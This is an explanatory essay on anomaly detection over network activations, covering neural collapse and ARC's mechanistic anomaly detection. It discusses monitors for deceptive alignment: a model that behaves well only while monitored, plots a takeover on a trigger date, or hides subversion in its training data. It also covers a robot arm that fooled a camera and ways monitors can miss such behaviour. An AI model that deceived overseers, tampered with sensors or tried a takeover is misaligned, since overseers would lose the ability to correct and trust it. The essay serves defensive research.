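# Can the geometry of a trained network reveal inputs it was never trained on? Neural collapse and mechanistic anomaly detection

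## Background: activations, training data and anomaly scores

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to examples. Its developers can check its behaviour on some inputs, such as the training examples, held-out test cases and any conversations a reviewer reads, but after release it also receives inputs they haven't checked. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim about an autonomous system holds only within the operating conditions its engineers specified, so something has to detect when the system leaves them. One place to look is the long series of intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to each answer. If those numbers follow a pattern on familiar inputs, can we use departures from the pattern to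 detect inputs on which nobody has checked the network's behaviour?

### Layers, activations and the training distribution

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its fitted weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is the layer's activation, or representation, for that input. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers speak of activations as near or far from one another, and of their geometry.

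The activations that matter most here are those in the last layer before an image classifier's output. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) splits the network there into a feature extractor, which turns the image x into a vector h(x), and a final layer, which turns h(x) into one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which look like probabilities. When the vector has more entries than there are classes, part of it has no effect on the logits. A detector can still use that part because it is present in the activations.

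A language model is also built in layers, with a vector for each piece of text at each layer. In most work on these models, researchers read the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

The training distribution is the assumed source of the training examples, and it describes which kinds of input occur and how often. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors on images, calls a second distribution "out of distribution" if nearly all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has almost none, as with photographs of cars shown to an animal classifier. Milder departures include covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same (a camera system trained by day and used at night), and semantic shift, in which new classes appear. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurry picture of a dog as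 in-distribution for a dog classifier because a correct answer is still available, though a safety engineer might want a detector to flag the blur.

An input is off-distribution only relative to a stated set of data. The boundary is harder to draw for language models because their first round of training includes a large part of the written internet. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore define "new" relative to a restricted set of safety-training conversations, and they acknowledge that not all of their test cases are new relative to the earlier training.

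### Unusual inputs, activations and outputs, and harmful ones

The word "anomalous" is often used for four different properties. An input can be of an unfamiliar kind, its activations can lie far from the usual ones, the output can be unusual (for instance, by spreading its probability over many classes), and the output can be harmful. Experiments show that each can occur without the others.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Although dogs were new to the network, its activations for them largely overlapped those for cats, because nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. A standard distance score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

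An unfamiliar input can also produce an ordinary-looking output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Conversely, familiar inputs can produce uncertain outputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers' predictions were markedly less certain for these photographs, even though they come from the training distribution. Scores based on uncertainty separated them from images outside that distribution with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

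Harm is a separate property, because unusual inputs can be harmless. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili. A monitor that combined a guard model (a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe) with a distance score on activations flagged 98.4% of them, at a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none. After the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's examples of normal text, the combined monitor's rate fell to 7.6%. This fix needed little data, but somebody first had to find the false alarms and judge them harmless. Familiar inputs can also be harmful. The same benchmark contains unsafe conversations from the same source as the training data. A detector of unusual activations therefore measures the second property directly and the other three only by inference. Mechanistic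 anomaly detection, which targets outputs that a model produces for unfamiliar reasons, is an attempt to justify that inference.

### How to build a detector

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from a reference set of trusted examples. For a classifier, this is usually the training set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, on which the model had learned to answer correctly, and tested on the hardest quarter. Feng and colleagues used the safe conversations in their training data. The choice of reference set determines what counts as abnormal, so Swahili text counts as abnormal if the set contains none.

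The next choice is which layer's activations to score. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), a study of medical images, describes the last hidden layer as the common choice, but it is not always the best. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found that earlier layers often separated foreign images better, and they combined the scores from all layers in a weighted sum. The choice of network also matters. Feng and colleagues got better results with activations from their trained guard model than with activations from the model it started from.

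The builder then runs the reference set through the network, records the activations and fits a description to them, which may be their average and spread or the recorded activations themselves. A new input's anomaly score measures how badly its activations match this description.

Last, a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual way to set it, which is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, score the reference examples, sort the scores and read off the cut-off. With 10,000 examples and a rate of 1%, the cut-off is the 9,900th smallest score. This method is useful because it needs no examples of anomalies, and the anomalies that matter are the ones nobody has collected. The false alarm rate is guaranteed only for new inputs that resemble the reference set, not for harmless inputs of a new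 kind, as the Swahili result showed. The threshold can also depend on few examples. Feng and colleagues set their 1% threshold on 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 of them determine it.

### The basic scores

The simplest score uses the network's output instead of its activations. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured confidence by the largest softmax probability and treated low confidence as a warning sign. This score is still useful despite the 91% confidence on noise, because confidence tends to be somewhat lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high. In the digit experiment, it separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

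Lee and colleagues moved the measurement to the activations, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

D(x) = √[ (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ]

Here μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. For a classifier, Lee and colleagues compute one mean per class and a single Σ for all classes. They score an input by the negative of its squared distance to the nearest class mean, so a high score means normal. Detectors for language models, which have no obvious classes, generally use one mean for the whole reference set.

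Suppose the reference activations are two-dimensional, with mean at the origin, variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.01 along the second, and no correlation. Their standard deviations are then 2 and 0.1. A point 2 units out along the first axis has squared Mahalanobis distance 2²/4 = 1, so its distance is 1, which is unremarkable. A point only 0.5 units out along the second axis has squared distance 0.5²/0.01 = 25, so its distance is 5, which is extreme. Euclidean distance would rank the first point as farther from the mean. Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive to deviations in directions where normal activations are tightly packed. Neural collapse, the tendency of late training to shrink each class towards a point, is interesting for detection largely because it creates such directions.

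A tight direction raises the score for any deviation along it, relevant or not, and the detector misses anomalies that move activations along a loose direction. Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection by letting the detector keep only the directions that best separated a given set of foreign images. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. This selection isn't possible in practice because it requires examples of the anomalies in advance, and the directions that helped with one foreign dataset hurt with others.

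The formula also fits best when the activations of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, which they often do not. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the activations of each class for normality, and the activations failed the test. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the method's uneven performance across models to large differences in the length of activation vectors. Rescaling every vector to length one consistently improved the score across 44 models.

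Sun and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a nearest-neighbour score. It rescales the vectors to length one, stores those of the training set and takes the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored neighbour, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On a classifier trained on those photographs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 29% of foreign images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did much better on photographs of house numbers (9% wrongly accepted against 28%) but much worse on pictures of places (84% against 48%). Because the results vary so much with the choice of anomaly, I would not infer a general ranking from them.

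Breunig and colleagues introduced local outlier factor in 2000, and Johnston and colleagues applied it to language models. It adjusts for local density by comparing how densely reference points surround a new point with how densely they surround that point's neighbours. The score is near 1 when the two densities are similar and well above 1 when the new point is much more isolated than its neighbours. A small gap between a point and its neighbours can therefore be suspicious beside a tight cluster but normal inside a loose one.

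### Measuring a detector

At a fixed threshold, a detector's recall is the share of true anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It stays the same if we both swap which class we call "positive" and reverse the sign of the score.

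FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, does depend on which class counts as positive, and papers differ in that choice. Zhang and colleagues count anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, as do Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. Their FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. Li and colleagues also use FPR95 in this sense. Ben Ammar and colleagues report FPR95 without stating the positive class in their main text.

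The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose 90 of 100 anomalies score above all 100 normal inputs, and the other ten score in the middle of the normal range. AUROC is 0.95. If the threshold is set to accept 95 of the normal inputs, the detector also accepts those ten anomalies, and FPR95 is 10%. If it is set to catch 95 of the anomalies, it must drop to the middle of the normal range, where it flags half the normal inputs, and FPR95 is 50%.

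None of these figures reflects how rare anomalies are. Suppose a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million conversations, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 50 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore be useless as an alarm, which is why Feng and colleagues instead report recall at a fixed 1% false positive rate. Hodge and colleagues likewise want developers to state in advance the false positive rate they require at a given true positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" is not a testable target.

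### Near and far

Results also depend on how much the foreign inputs differ from the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues treat other collections of everyday objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance is highly effective on far inputs but often fails on near ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern in text. When they trained a grammatical tagger on newspaper prose, softmax confidence detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but words from blogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

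The gap between near and far inputs is partly a matter of definition. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no obvious line between the two, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets from outside ImageNet by how hard detectors found them, and called the easier ones far.

Inputs that look very different to a person are not always far apart in a network's activations. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits shown to models trained on medical images. A network pretrained on varied images, with no further training, had the opposite weakness. Its nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 0.9% on inputs from outside the specialised field, but 79.7% on unfamiliar classes within it.

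## The argument for detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

A developer using a distance score on activations as an alarm for bad behaviour needs a reason to expect unfamiliar activations and bad behaviour to occur together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI under human control, has made the most developed attempt to give one. Its founder, Paul Christiano, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has computed internally, including information its users cannot check.

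### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras pointed at it, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner uses the predictions to choose between plans for guarding the diamond, and prefers plans after which the diamond still appears on camera. But the predicted pictures can be identical whether the diamond stays put, a thief swaps it for a fake, or somebody tampers with the cameras, so the owner can't tell from the pictures which of these will happen.

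Now suppose the owner also has a set of past situations in which the diamond appeared safe and really was safe. A diamond that looks the same from several angles, minute after minute, is a very specific pattern of pixels, so something about the model's weights must explain why it predicts that pattern so often. Christiano calls an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs a mechanistic explanation. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so successive frames match. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but only because the thief built the fake to reflect light in the same way, so the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. Christiano proposes finding the usual explanation on the trusted situations and then testing, for each new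 input, whether it still accounts for the output.

Christiano suspects that a thief cannot make the diamond keep appearing on camera for the normal reason. Even an atom-for-atom replica would appear there for a different reason. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but with the replica, a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. If some action did fully preserve the normal reason, Christiano would be willing to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

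### The formal version

In the general form, f is a function that turns an input into a number. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. D is the trusted dataset, on which f varies around its mean E[f]. Given a new input x*, Christiano asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new ones.

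Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether the model produced its output on x* for an unusual reason, while an ordinary outlier detector looks for signs that some other process produced the input. The results can differ because a model may handle an ordinary input in a new way or a strange input as usual. One of Christiano's examples is a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may produce the wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant. The text can be the same in both cases, but a detector whose trusted examples all come from the first case should flag the second.

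Christiano considers a simplified setting in which the pattern can arise for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on D. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but if the owner prepared D carefully, the bad ones have a total probability below some small ε. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern on D could then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector searches for such a set that leaves the output on x* unexplained, and flags x* if it finds one.

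Suppose the pattern can arise in three ways, which account for 60%, 39.99% and 0.01% of it on D, and ε is 0.1%. If it arises on x* in the 0.01% way, the other two ways together explain 99.99% of the pattern on D but nothing about x*, so the detector flags x*. If it arises on x* in the 39.99% way, the detector does not flag x*, because the other two ways cover only about 60% of the pattern and every admissible set must therefore include the 39.99% way.

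The rule deliberately errs toward flagging outputs, and it can flag ordinary ones. Christiano describes a model with a billion equally common reasons for objects to stay put, and an ε of one in a billion. The detector can then leave out any single reason, so it can't tell a diamond staying put for an ordinary reason from tampering. He thinks a smaller ε would usually fix this. He is more worried about what counts as a reason. If a reason could be any hand-picked set of inputs, somebody could include or exclude x* at will, and the rule would be meaningless.

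### A partial explanation that fails

Erik Jenner, who works on a more empirical form of the idea, reaches it from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute. Suppose the vault's predictor first computes the state of the vault (diamond safe, diamond stolen behind a screen that shows a diamond, or diamond visibly gone) and then the picture. Researchers who study it only on inputs without tampering will find the part that represents a safe diamond and its connection to the picture. They will also see other parts whose purpose they never learn, because those parts don't matter on those inputs. When a thief puts up a screen, the network predicts a picture of a diamond although the part for "diamond safe" is inactive. The researchers' partial explanation cannot account for this output, and they can treat that failure as the alarm.

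The researchers only needed to know which parts sufficed to produce the output on trusted inputs, not what those parts meant. A program could search for such a set without any human understanding it, which makes the problem look easier than full interpretability. Jenner also includes much cruder methods in the same family, such as fitting a Gaussian to the activations. These methods treat activations as meaningless vectors and ignore how the network computes with them, but he expects them to be strong baselines.

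I think one objection to this version, which a reader raised with Jenner, is hard to avoid. The predictor may never have computed whether the diamond was there, and may instead have predicted only what the camera would show, on both trusted and tampered inputs. The same parts would then explain both outputs, so the method would find no anomaly. Jenner agreed that something more is needed for cases people cannot check.

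### Where checking runs out

Most of the damage that developers fear would happen on inputs they have not checked. Some actions are so harmful that even one would be unacceptable, however well the model behaves on average. When a detector flags an input, Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on that input. He accepts that this would be inadequate where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or where nobody can judge the flagged input.

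A system can also corrupt the measurements that its overseers depend on. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, Neyman (2023) describes a simulated robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera would have exposed this trick, but Neyman is concerned about systems capable enough to look for whatever gap their overseers have left. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that choosing actions by their predicted results adds to the danger, because people risk choosing ones whose results merely look good.

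The hardest case is a model that behaves well only while someone is monitoring it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Mark Xu, then at ARC, described such a system in an interview with Filan (2023). It constantly evaluates whether it could get away with murder. During training it always concludes that it could not, so no amount of good behaviour in training rules out disaster afterwards.

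Reading a model's written reasoning is the obvious alternative to measuring its activations, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make it more urgent to inspect activations directly, but don't make doing so more likely to work.

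### Day 50, and how much novelty to tolerate

Filan gave Xu a test case in which a model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over on day 50. Training covers only the first 40 days. Filan asked whether anything is anomalous on day 50, since the model runs the same check every day.

Xu answers that a good explanation of the model's behaviour in training has to include the step "this check always came out the same way". On day 50 that step is false, so the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the model is about to do. More generally, Xu would flag any quantity that was effectively constant in training and then took another value. He acknowledges a drawback, which is that the same rule flags the date 2024 when a model trained before 2024 first encounters it.

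How much this drawback matters depends on the setting, and Xu and Jenner both draw the same distinction. In what Jenner calls in-distribution anomaly detection, the developer is happy to flag everything that differs from the trusted data. This suits rare, high-stakes failures in familiar work, provided people can collect trusted data that covers nearly everything the system will encounter. In off-distribution anomaly detection, the detector must pass some new inputs as normal. Developers face this setting whenever people can vouch only for easy cases but the model will work on hard ones.

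In the in-distribution setting, new inputs come from the same source as the trusted samples. Xu argues that if a million trusted samples contain no disaster, the disaster's rate is probably not much more than one in a million, because a more common disaster would probably have turned up. By the same reasoning, Xu expects a detector that flags every unseen mechanism to raise false alarms at a rate of about one over the size of the dataset, so more data lowers the rate.

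However, the bound applies to each mechanism separately, and the total can be far larger. If normal traffic involves a million harmless mechanisms, each with a probability of one in a million, about 37% of them (1/e) will not have appeared after a million samples, so the detector will flag about 37% of normal inputs. Xu's estimate is therefore safe only if a few mechanisms cover nearly all normal behaviour. Xu gives a reason to hope they do. A network that has learned to add will use the same procedure on larger numbers than it has seen, and that should not count as a new mechanism. It is an open question whether most of what a large model does generalises this way.

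### From reasons to regions of activation space

Neyman connects this argument to distance through the intuition that a model completing a task and a model working out how to deceive its overseers are probably computing different things, so their activations should differ systematically. A detector that measures departures from a reference set can exploit this difference only if three conditions hold.

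*Normal computation occupies a small region of activation space.* If activations from trusted inputs are scattered almost everywhere, there is little room outside the normal region for an anomaly to fall. Developers can check this condition without any examples of anomalies, which makes it the easiest of the three to study. A detector fitted to a limited sample of the region must also be able to recognise the rest as normal, which it could not do in the earlier example of a million rare mechanisms.

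*A bad reason moves activations out of that region.* This is plausible in the vault example, because the model has to represent the screen somewhere to predict the right picture when a badly placed screen lets some background show. But a network may represent the difference faintly, at a layer that nobody monitors, or not at all, as with the dogs whose activations overlapped those of cats.

*Benign novelty mostly leaves activations inside the region.* This condition failed completely for the harmless Swahili conversations that set off a monitor almost every time. Off-distribution detection needs all three conditions, but a developer in the in-distribution setting can do without this one, because flagging everything new is acceptable there.

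The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because whatever makes activations sensitive to an unfamiliar reason may make them just as sensitive to an unfamiliar topic.

Neyman gives two reasons not to rely on plain outlier detection over activations. First, it treats all directions as equally important, though some influence the model's behaviour much more than others. Mahalanobis distance weights directions, but not by their effect on the output. Second, the relevant difference may not be a simple function of the activations. It could depend, for instance, on the product of three of them.

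A small example shows how Mahalanobis distance can completely miss an anomaly. Let three activations each be +1 or −1, and suppose that their product is always +1 on trusted inputs. The four allowed combinations, equally common, are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each activation has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated, so the covariance matrix is the identity. The combination (−1, −1, −1) never occurs on trusted inputs, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3, the same as that of every normal point. A nearest-neighbour score would flag it, since the closest normal point is 2 units away, but could easily miss it if there were hundreds of other activations that varied for unrelated reasons.

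ARC proposes finding the features that causally explain why the model does well on D, and looking for outliers only among those. If the same features predict the model's good score on x*, the model passes. This would answer both of Neyman's complaints, but it requires first explaining why the model does well on D.

### Nanobots, schemers and small betrayals

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of the programme. ARC supported him in writing the posts. His criticism of mechanistic anomaly detection starts with the example of a robbery.

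Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm, shoots the thief's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The trusted set contains no nanobots, yet a detector would have to classify the diamond as being on camera for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would place this rescue on the normal side and camera tampering on the other. Colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector would raise false alarms in cases like this but expected them to require outlandish events, whereas Matolcsi feared that a slightly different drill might be enough. Matolcsi also doubts that this disagreement has much content while nobody has an algorithm to test.

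The original proposal has a more ordinary version of the same difficulty. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted situation, a clever defence against a thief is as new as tampering, and Christiano accepted that the detector might treat both as equally anomalous. An ARC researcher who replied under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) listed false positives among the objections that seemed most serious. How much they matter depends on what the detector is used for. Christiano argues that for catching deceptive models it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. This is reasonable only if unfamiliar situations are uncommon and people can judge them.

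Matolcsi's next case is a schemer, a model with a long-term aim of gaining power. It behaves well in training because that serves its aim, and it later attacks for the same reason. When the reason is described this broadly, there is no change for the detector to find, but a narrower description brings back the nanobot problem.

Christiano and Jenner would both answer that "it served the aim" is too shallow an explanation. Christiano suggests that in training the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and that in an attack they vary because its strategy does. Jenner wants the explanation to cover why a given output served the aim, which should involve the model's own estimate of whether it could succeed. Matolcsi grants that a suitable line might exist but sees no reason why it must. The day-50 example suggests that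 each side is right in a different case. If one internal quantity represents "I could get away with it now" and had the same value throughout training, a detector can watch for a change in that value. But if the model weighed its chances afresh on every input, with results that varied throughout training, there would be no such constant, and an attack could come from the same calculation that produced its ordinary outputs.

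The schemer may also have been slightly disloyal all along. If it slipped small, invisible acts of subversion into its work during training, the trusted set contains them and the detector learns them as normal. Christiano's ε allows for some bad reasons in the trusted data, but whoever chooses ε can't see those bad reasons, and a larger ε brings more false alarms. Xu told Filan that he simply wants to assume a clean dataset. I don't think a better detector can replace that assumption, because the detector can only flag what is absent from the trusted data.

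ARC often works on an easier version of the problem in which anomalies are clearly defined. A slow, trusted model can solve the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one, and the detector must flag when the fast model departs from what the slow model would do, without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. Suppose the slow model exhaustively searches all continuations of a chess game, and the fast one is a strong chess network. They will often choose the same move, but the network's activations may not correspond to the steps of the search in any way a detector could use.

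### The fragility of sensor tampering

ARC has proposed a way to tell the heroic nanobots from the doctored cameras. The first version, in Christiano's 2022 essay, uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that one fact makes both sensors give good readings, whether no thief came or the AI stopped one in some unheard-of way. A thief who tampers has to fake the camera and plate readings separately. The detector should therefore check whether the usual explanation accounts for the agreement between the sensors as well as for each reading. The explanation still accounts for the agreement when the AI uses a novel defence, because the diamond is safe, but after tampering it can account for each reading and leave their agreement unexplained.

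Matolcsi describes a later form that deletes half of the actions the AI proposes and uses the predictor to work out what the cameras would then show. Half of an honest defence may well fail, in which case all the cameras show an empty vault. Half of a tampering plan may alter one camera's feed but not the other's, so that one shows a diamond and the other doesn't. If any partial version of the plan produces such a contradiction, the plan involved tampering.

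Matolcsi considers this idea clever but has several doubts. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of actions, though a good search might cope. An AI could also hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. Removing some of its actions would then no longer leave the tampering half done, because the people or the other AI would do either the whole job or none of it. ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will deal with the second camera", instead of actions. But the explanation of an honest defence includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the cameras would still agree if ARC deleted one of those.

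The method can also wrongly flag an AI that is protecting the cameras. Suppose a thief is trying to tamper with them and the AI is defending each one. Deleting half of the AI's actions would let the thief tamper with half of the cameras, which would then contradict the others. ARC acknowledged this weakness but had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. Matolcsi's more basic objection is that nobody had worked out how to carry out the deletions, or why ARC's explanations would be the right tool for doing so. The idea doesn't help a plain distance score, which measures where activations lie, not what would happen if part of the plan were missing.

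### Heuristic explanations in 2026

ARC's version depends on having explanations of what a network does. Proofs seem out of reach for large networks, so ARC looks for heuristic explanations. These use reasonable assumptions to calculate a result, such as treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and a better argument can later overturn that result.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete goal. ARC wants to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, and to do so at least as well as the usual method of running the network on many random inputs. Success would matter most for rare disasters, which random samples are unlikely to contain.

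In May 2026 ARC reached this target for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights and random inputs. The method, cumulant propagation, starts from statistics of the inputs (means, variances and their higher-order counterparts) and computes the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output. For wide networks, it gives more accurate estimates than sampling for the same amount of computation, and does so without running the network. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no good or bad behaviour to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

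ARC has also changed its answer to one of Matolcsi's main objections. Some facts have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and an explanation must take them as given. Matolcsi asks what then stops an explanation from also taking "the model tells the truth" as given. In a 2026 reply under Matolcsi's post, ARC abandoned its earlier view that some facts of logic might also go unexplained. It now takes the clearer but far more demanding position that everything inside a computation has an explanation, and that only facts about data from the outside world may be taken as given, with a preference for simple ones. The honesty of a large model is about as complicated as the model, so it would not qualify.

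In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of ARC's plan that is now mostly on hold. He reports that nobody has turned the hope for MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He writes, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", though some of his colleagues remain optimistic.

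Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He gives less than even odds to the riskier of his two bets, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. In reply to comments on the piece, he says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

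Christiano also describes an alarm that doesn't require defining an unusual reason. An overseer with a good estimator could ask at any time how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This alarm would fail if the takeover were so complete that an investigation would find nothing. To detect such a takeover, the overseer has to refer to the causes of the observations, not just the observations themselves, which is also the problem in the example of the diamond and the cameras. He considers this problem unsolved and has given it little attention recently because he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck.

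Until such explanations exist, researchers have to build detectors from cruder descriptions of normal activations, and these detectors depend on the three conditions actually being true of trained networks. In early tests on language models, Johnston and colleagues found detectors that did well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks.

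## Theory: why training packs each class into a point, and what happens far away

A distance score can work only if normal computation occupies a small region of activation space. There is a mathematical reason to expect this in image classifiers, at least for the training examples. Developers usually keep training a classifier after it labels every training example correctly, because the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) can still fall as confidence rises. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this period the terminal phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They found that during this phase the last-layer activations of the training examples settle into a very regular pattern, which they called neural collapse.

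### The four properties

Take a classifier with C classes and the same number of training examples in each. Let h_ic be the last-layer activation of the i-th training example of class c, μ_c the mean activation of class c, and μ_G the mean activation over all classes. The final layer has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit, w_c·h + b_c. Papyan and colleagues describe four limits that training approaches.

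NC1, variability collapse, means that the spread within each class vanishes:

Σ_W = average over i and c of (h_ic − μ_c)(h_ic − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

NC2 concerns the class means. Measured from μ_G, they become equally long, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short:

‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_j − μ_G‖ → 0 and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_j − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1), for all c ≠ j

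NC3, self-duality, means that the final layer's weight vectors line up with the centred class means. If W has the vectors w_c as its rows and M has the vectors μ_c − μ_G as its columns, then

Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Finally, NC4 means that the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean:

argmax over c of (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin over c of ‖h − μ_c‖

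The NC4 rule gives an answer for any activation h, however unusual. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) points out that a simplex divides the whole space into C identical cones, one around each class mean. Every activation therefore falls into some class or on a border, and the rule has no "none of the above" option, so a detector has to supply one.

### Angles and spare dimensions

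The value −1/(C − 1) follows from the centring. Let v_1 to v_C be the centred class means, all of length r, with the same angle θ between every pair. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = ‖v_1 + … + v_C‖² = C r² + C(C − 1) r² cos θ

Solving for cos θ gives −1/(C − 1). No arrangement with equal angles can have wider ones, because a smaller cosine would make the squared length of the sum negative. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2, so the class means sit 120 degrees apart at the corners of a triangle. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. With a thousand classes, the angle is about 90.06 degrees, so the class means are almost perpendicular.

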